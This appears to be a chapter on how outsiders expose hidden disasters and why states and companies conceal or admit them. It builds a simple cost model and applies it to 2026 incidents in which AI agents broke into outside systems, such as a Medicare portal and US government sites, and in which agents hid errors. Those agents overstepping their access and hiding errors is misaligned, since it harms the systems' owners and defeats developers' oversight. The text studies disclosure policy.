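ProMED's November 2023 alert also concerned respiratory disease in China, but this time outsiders could get an answer quickly. On 21 November a Taiwanese television channel reported that children's hospitals in Beijing and Liaoning province were "overwhelmed with sick children". ProMED relayed the report with an editor's note about a possible widespread outbreak of an undiagnosed illness, according to CodeBlue's *WHO Requests Information From China On Mystery Child Pneumonia Outbreak*. The note also listed unknowns, such as when the outbreak had started.

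The WHO formally asked China for laboratory results the next day. The Hindu (2023) reported that Chinese health officials and the Beijing Children's Hospital told the WHO on 23 November that they had found no unusual or new pathogens. The hospitals were treating more children than usual, but known infections explained the increase. ProMED's report was accurate about the crowded wards, and it would have been a false alarm only for readers who took it as news of a hidden epidemic.

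The WHO had to rely on information from China, which had been unreliable in January 2020, but this time the explanation fitted what was already known. *Increase in respiratory disease among children in mainland China* notes that Chinese officials had announced a rise in respiratory illness at a press conference on 13 November, before anyone accused them of hiding one. The WHO had also been following China's disease surveillance data since mid-October.

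### What mistaken accusations cost

A false report may harm an innocent person or country. The Illinois report led ICS-CERT to state publicly that it had no evidence of malicious activity by Mimlitz's company. North Korea, which has a long record of hacking, could have been punished for an attack that someone else had designed to look like its work.

The danger is greater between nuclear powers. After the Kara Sea alert, the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and an American diplomat protested in Moscow. Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. American law made the US halt to nuclear testing partly conditional on Russia's, so misreading seismograms could have helped restart tests in Nevada. Similarly, a government that wrongly believed a rival had lost control of a military AI system might relax the limits on its own systems.

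False reports also help governments dismiss true ones. In May 1986 Soviet officials accused Americans of spreading a "propaganda cloud" about Chernobyl, and the exaggerated figure of 2,000 deaths gave them a good example. Their complaint drew attention to an exaggeration that their own secrecy had encouraged, while they were hiding thousands of hospital patients.

### Checks before publication

In most of these cases, someone already had the evidence that would correct the mistake.

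| Claim | Who had the evidence | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 deaths at Chernobyl | Soviet authorities | No clear correction at the time |
| Nuclear test in the Arctic | Monitoring centre in Arlington | 80 days after the tremor |
| Russian hack of a water pump | The contractor | 13 days |
| North Korean attack on the Olympics | Anyone with a copy of the program | A few weeks |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan by August 2019 | Anyone with the images and Baidu's search data | About a week, for the main criticisms |
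| Hidden epidemic among Chinese children | Chinese hospitals | Two days |

Asking privately is often the easiest way to check a suspicion. Mimlitz said he could have cleared up the confusion with one phone call. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in much the same way, and Swarmchasers questioned Tencent before publishing its full account. The Americans also approached Moscow privately about the Kara Sea, but they had already reached a conclusion and were delivering a protest.

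Asking first gives a guilty government time to destroy evidence or prepare a false explanation, like the tainted-meat account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An investigator can reduce this risk by saving copies of the evidence before asking and by setting a deadline for the answer, as the WHO's rules do.

When investigators publish their data, other people can find mistakes. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct the Wuhan counts from a graph. In September 1997 the director of the Arlington centre was due to present an analysis concluding that the Kara Sea tremor was most likely an earthquake, but defence officials objected and the centre withdrew it. The government kept describing the tremor as suspicious for another two months, which might have been harder if he had given the talk. Some data must stay secret to protect informants. Published samples can also help forgers, so investigators may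 want to hold back a few details that only genuine evidence would match.

Investigators should also state how confident they are, and word this so that it stays in when someone shortens the report. The specialists who examined the Kara Sea tremor had doubts, but policymakers received a message that omitted those doubts. The consultant who publicised the Illinois report complained that nobody had marked it as preliminary.

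The confidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. In the example above, waiting for two independent alarms before accusing anyone would reduce false accusations from 999 to about ten, but increase missed events from ten to 19 of the 100 real ones. A government can take precautions at home on much weaker evidence. When the Forsmark plant was evacuated over a leak that did not exist, most workers lost only part of a day.

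## From exposure to admission: how detection changes the choice to conceal

Outsiders can establish that an event happened and still get no admission from the state or company responsible. The table compares 17 events, from the Kyshtym explosion to Tencent's agents. The acknowledgment gap starts on the day outsiders made the event public.

| Event | Outside detection public | Attribution | Acknowledgment | Gap | Admission |
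|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Nov 1976 | Dec 1979 | June 1989 | 12 years 7 months | Mostly full |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Jan 1980 | Nov 1994 | May 1992 | 12 years 4 months | Partial |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 28 April | Same day | Same day | 8½ hours | Partial, fuller by August |
| HIV in Henan, 1990s | 1999 | 1995, in secret | Aug 2001 | About 2 years | Partial |
| SARS in Beijing, 2003 | 8 April | Same day | 20 April | 12 days | Mostly full |
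| Stuxnet | June 2010 | June 2012, in the press | None | | Absent |
| Unit 61398's hacking | 2013 | 2013 | None | | Absent |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | October | By 2019 | None | | Absent |
| Nyonoksa explosion, 2019 | 8 August | Same day | Same day | Under a day | Partial |
| Rocket at Semnan, 2019 | 29 August | Same day | 2 September | 4 days | Full, as far as outsiders know |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan, 2019 | 30 December | 31 December | 31 December | About a day | Partial |
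| SolarWinds | Dec 2020 | April 2021 | None | | Absent |
| Submarine near Wuhan, 2024 | September | September | None | | Absent |
| Ship launch at Chongjin, 2025 | 22 May | Same day | Same day | None | Mostly full |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | 16 July | 20 July | 21 July | 5 days | Partial, fuller in August |
| German wiki, 2026 | 4 September | Same day | 5 September | 1 day | Partial |
| Tencent's agents, 2026 | 4 October | 14 October | 16 October | 12 days | Partial |

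Nine admissions came within two weeks and three took about two years or longer, with none in between. Five events remain unacknowledged, including three cyber operations, where an admission would mean confessing to an attack rather than an accident.

Denials probably help explain the lack of admissions between two weeks and two years. Officials face most of the questions in the first days, and once they have denied an event, admitting it also means admitting that they lied. New leaders can admit it more easily. The Soviet Union acknowledged Kyshtym under Gorbachev, nearly 32 years after the explosion, and Yeltsin acknowledged the Sverdlovsk accident after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

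However, these seventeen well-known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The table leaves out events that nobody has exposed, so it can't show how often concealment succeeds. Its three AI cases all involve companies, whose quick answers are poor evidence of how a government would behave after an accident in its own laboratory.

### What shortens the gap

Physical evidence helps outsiders get an admission but doesn't guarantee one. In the three cases with the longest gaps between exposure and admission, the first evidence was testimony or inference, which officials could dismiss. OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed the German wiki messages a day after researchers published them. But Russia still denies the ruthenium release despite more than 1,300 measurements.

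Harm to other countries explains part of the difference between the ruthenium release and Chernobyl, because Chernobyl's neighbours needed information to protect people. It can't be the whole explanation, because Russia, Iran and North Korea all admitted accidents within days although no foreigner was hurt. Many people at home already knew about the accidents at Nyonoksa and Chongjin.

A question from outside is most effective when the asker already has part of the answer. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking ability. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company had waited nearly two months to tell the public. The Journal could presumably have printed much of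 the story anyway, so Google would have gained little by staying silent. When the IAEA asked 43 countries about the ruthenium, it had measurements but no evidence from inside a plant, and no government admitted anything. The International Health Regulations put more pressure on governments, because they set a deadline and let the WHO share what it knows if a government refuses to cooperate.

An admission is also easier when it does the company less harm. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular, a start-up that tests AI security, had run the tests for both companies and for Google. Meta had less to lose than Anthropic by admitting its case, because the problem no longer looked peculiar to one company and Irregular's other customers could expect questions. Google still said nothing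 for another six weeks.

OpenAI's reporting framework was meant to make admissions routine, but admissions still bring bad publicity. When OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six incidents, the Irish Times covered them in *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), under a headline about AI systems that "hid errors".

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that disclosing an accident costs a government D, in lost trade, embarrassment and compensation. If the government conceals the accident and outsiders expose it, it pays D anyway, plus an added penalty F for having hidden it. If nobody exposes the accident, it pays nothing. When the probability of exposure is p, concealment costs p(D + F) on average. It therefore pays to conceal when

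p(D + F) < D, or p < D/(D + F)

With D = 10 and F = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 0.4. A government that expects the chance of exposure to be below 0.4 does better to keep quiet.

To expose an event, outsiders must detect it, attribute it to the right source and persuade people that they are right. Suppose they have a 0.8 chance of detecting it, a 0.6 chance of attributing it correctly once they detect it and a 0.7 chance of being believed once they have named the source. The chance of exposure, p, is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The government loses 8.4 on average if it conceals and 10 if it discloses, so it conceals. If better forensic methods raise the chance of attribution to 0.8, p rises to about 0.45 and the average loss from concealment rises to 11.2, so the government does better to disclose.

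Because p is the product of the three chances, the same improvement raises it most when made to the smallest one. If every accident were detected but the other two chances stayed the same, p would rise only to 0.42, which is barely enough.

Outsiders can also change the decision without improving detection. At the original p of 0.34, a penalty above about 20 would make concealment the worse choice. Other countries could also offer medical help to a government that comes forward, or promise not to impose trade bans on it. If this reduced the loss from voluntary disclosure, originally 10, to below 8.4, and the loss from being caught stayed at 25, disclosure would be the better choice.

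The government acts on its own estimate of p, which may differ from the true chance, so a secret detector does not deter concealment. Dobrynin's argument in the Politburo fits this model, because he favored disclosing the Chernobyl accident on the grounds that the Americans would notice it.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes a single decision-maker who knows the facts, but leaders sometimes do not know them. In April 1986, Soviet leaders at first believed the Chernobyl fire was out. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that this had happened without the company's knowledge. No penalty for concealment can make a company disclose an incident it has not noticed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded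 a separate failing, that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

Reporting an accident may end a local official's career, while the harm from hiding it falls mostly on other people. If reporting does the official 10 units of harm and being caught adds only 2, the official keeps quiet unless the probability of exposure is above the threshold of 0.83. Punishment can make officials more or less willing to report. In 2003 China removed its health minister after the hidden SARS cases in Beijing came out, which gave other officials a reason to fear being caught. North Korea arrested four officials over the failed ship launch itself, which raises D and gives the next shipyard manager who discovers a fault more reason to hide it.

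A government can also benefit from delay, since a few weeks of silence may let it repair a reactor, finish a weapons test or get past an election. If the time gained is worth 2, the government does better by concealing whenever p is below (10 + 2)/25, or 0.48, so the improved p of 0.45 is no longer enough to deter it. Delay also weakens the evidence, as it may have done at Mayak.

Finally, the penalty F may be small. Russia has suffered no obvious penalty for denying the ruthenium release. With F = 5 the threshold rises to 0.67, and with no penalty, concealment is the better choice unless exposure is certain. American companies are close to facing no penalty for concealing incidents with AI agents. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. The main federal law against hacking applies only if prosecutors can prove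 that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult when no person chose the target. The remaining penalty is mostly damage to the company's reputation.

False alarms are common because concealed disasters are rare. They also weaken the threat of exposure by making people less likely to believe outsiders next time.

### How better detection can backfire

A government that expects exposure may admit only part of what happened. Suppose p has risen to 0.45, so the government loses 10 if it discloses everything and an average of 11.2 if it conceals everything. It announces "a minor incident" and loses 5. Journalists lose interest, and the chance that outsiders expose the rest falls to 0.2. If they do, the government loses the remaining 5 plus the penalty of 15. Its average loss is therefore 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 9, less than under either alternative. Partial admission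 remains the best choice as long as the chance of further exposure is below 0.25.

This may explain why partial admissions are so common in the table. When Soviet experts gave a detailed account of Chernobyl in August 1986, for example, they still put most of the blame on the operators. Outsiders therefore need to keep asking for the quantity released, the cause and the original records after a first admission.

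Governments can also punish insiders. If the police reprimand one doctor and others become afraid to speak, the chance of detection might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Even with the better attribution, p would then be 0.28, and the government would again do better by concealing the disaster. Shutting down radiation stations after an accident, as Russia may have done in 2019, also lowers the chance of detection.

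A third response is to move dangerous work somewhere outsiders can't see it. With AI this is hard to criticise, because the same measures can make accidents less likely. Tencent responded to its agents' behaviour by tightening access controls and monitoring, according to The Straits Times. An agent confined to a closed network can't break into a hospital, but if it sabotages its developer's own systems, no outside server will have a record of it. Outsiders should want companies to isolate dangerous models, but they will then need another way to learn what happens inside, such as an inspector or an employee protected from retaliation.

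Reporting laws can also tempt companies not to look for incidents. California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. A company that searches its old records may find accidents it must report and victims it must contact, but it can truthfully claim ignorance if it never searches. OpenAI and Anthropic did search their records in 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. A law could encourage such searches by punishing companies for failing to keep or review records and by being lenient about old incidents they find and report themselves.

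### Why states that know may not tell

The model also assumes that whoever detects the accident will publish the evidence. Foreign intelligence services often don't, because publishing it could expose how they obtained it.

In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe a tradeoff governments face when deciding whether to publish evidence of a violation. Publishing can turn others against the violator, but it can also lead the violator, or anyone else, to change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government. For example, publishing an intercepted call may lead the target to switch to another channel, and publishing an informant's report may get the informant imprisoned or killed.

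During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of the Soviet missiles, which won support for President Kennedy and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But a CIA memorandum the next year complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials kept this information to themselves, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries respond.

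Publishing evidence does little harm if the target can't adapt, for instance because it lacks the money to move a laboratory underground, or if the detection method is about to become known anyway. Commercial satellite images are therefore easier to publish than intercepted messages. Publication is riskier for AI incidents, because evidence of an accident inside a foreign laboratory would probably come from an informant or from access to the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory could quickly cut off either one.

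Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that works like "a kind of bank vault", able to receive secret evidence, check it and act on it without publishing it. They concede that governments would still choose what to submit, and so could report their rivals and spare their friends. A government considering concealment would also have to believe that the organisation might receive such evidence. Otherwise p would stay low in its calculation, and the organisation would do little to deter it.

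Silence after an accusation is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent party can also stay quiet to protect trade secrets. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry in 1998, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped clear it. An AI developer whose logs would disprove an accusation might refuse to release them because they reveal how it trains its models.

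### The model applied to AI incidents

When an AI agent acts on outside systems, the victim has records but may never examine them, so detection is often the weakest step. Volunteers have improved it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. On the same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI's disclosure is what the model predicts if OpenAI knew that Transluce was about to publish, but Ortutay's chronology does not establish that it knew.

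Attribution would be harder if a government were responsible, because a government can rent servers through a front company. Even Transluce was not always sure who was responsible. Three days later, it reported that agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The tactics resembled those it had attributed to OpenAI, but it was not confident enough to name the company. The Canadian government found no sign of a break-in.

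If someone steals a model, the thief and the victim both know, and both have reasons to stay silent. The thief wants to keep using the model. The victim would have to admit weak security, which might encourage other thieves and frighten customers, so D is high. A third country's government that learned of the theft by spying might not want to reveal how it found out. The chance of exposure is therefore low, but it suddenly becomes very high if the thief sells or publishes the weights. A victim that expects this to happen within months gains little by waiting to disclose the theft.

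When a dangerous event stays inside the developer's systems, exposure depends almost entirely on insiders. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that one speaks out with proof that everyone accepts. With D = 10, the penalty would have to exceed 90 to deter concealment, six times the figure in the example above. If the penalty stayed at 15, the cost of coming forward would have to fall below 2.5. Heavier fines alone are unlikely to be enough for such incidents. Letting developers report confidentially to a regulator, with no fine for the accident itself, could reduce the cost of coming forward, while whistleblower protection and inspections would raise the chance of exposure.

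### What companies tell investors

The SEC requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but their filings contain very little about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chincholikar and Chawla, who looked at filings made after AI incidents and found that companies rarely mention specific ones.

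Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 kinds of risk, and checked samples by hand. Half of the incidents belonged to a kind of risk that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

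The test was generous to companies because even a vague warning counted. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for 2% of harms to society. In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the kind of risk involved in the first incident but not the second.

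These figures are weaker evidence of concealment than they may appear. Every incident in the sample was already in a public database, so leaving it out of a filing did not keep it secret. In most cases the companies probably judged that investors would not care. The study still shows that someone looking for a hidden AI accident would learn little from these filings.

More specific duties may work better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also suggest that public authorities could hold companies accountable for harms to others, so that investors would care about those harms. In the decision model, however, a fine for the harm itself raises D. If D doubles to 20 while F stays at 15, the threshold for concealment rises from 0.4 to 0.57, so authorities would also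 need to increase the penalty for concealment.

### Has anyone exposed a state for hiding an AI incident?

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have exposed a state for concealing its own AI incident. The closest case is Australia's handling of the Medicare breach, in which the government was the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November at a senator's request.

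An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, before the company replied on 31 August to the members of Congress who had asked about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

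The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. Their worry suggests that expecting exposure affected the government's timing, though staff might also have wanted to finish checking the facts.

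Staying silent for 12 days after reading the email, with much of that time spent confirming and repairing the flaw, is hard to call concealment. OpenAI caused most of the delay. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, considers the late notice more worrying than the break-in because it showed that the company still wasn't identifying and disclosing such incidents properly. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

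The case also shows how a state's silence might begin. For more than a week, one agency knew about the incident and the prime minister's office did not. In a country where parliament can't demand the emails, outsiders might never learn whether the delay was deliberate.

### Proposals for international disclosure

The most prominent proposal is the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". One is that AI developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and "quick to report incidents". The others concern human control, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

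The proposal so far does not set a deadline, define an incident or specify a penalty. It covers reporting by developers but does not mention a duty for governments to warn each other, so a military laboratory that lost control of an AI agent could fall outside it. The treaty adopted after Chernobyl placed the duty to warn on states, regardless of who owned the reactor.

International agreement on a notification duty may be hard to reach. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, although they still disagreed about oversight and safety. A notification duty wouldn't necessarily need a new regulator, since each government could name an existing office as its contact point. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises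 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also put an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. If the talks stall, British developers may have no new duty either.

At a United Nations meeting, a Latin American speaker called for terminology and incident reporting to be similar enough for countries to compare evidence, while each sets its own pace. Experts at a 2025 roundtable in Athens were cautious about how much companies would disclose voluntarily. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among their findings that incidents come to light too late and that disclosure is difficult to encourage.

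The OECD's public monitor already provides a common record, but it relies on news reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, which has an AI-generated summary, attributes the wiki messages and the Hugging Face attack to the same agents, but the researchers who found the messages think different groups were involved. Reports from developers could correct such mistakes.

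Only the European Union has begun to test whether it can enforce a duty of this kind across borders. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding, so OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to report. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but their definition of a reportable incident is essentially the same as California's narrow one, which no breakout so far has clearly met.

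Governments could also require victims to report. A British bill would require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, so the government could learn of an AI agent's intrusion even if the developer stayed silent. The bill does not yet cover the government's own services. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the prime minister said AI tools had probably enabled, ministers promised only to review whether to include them.
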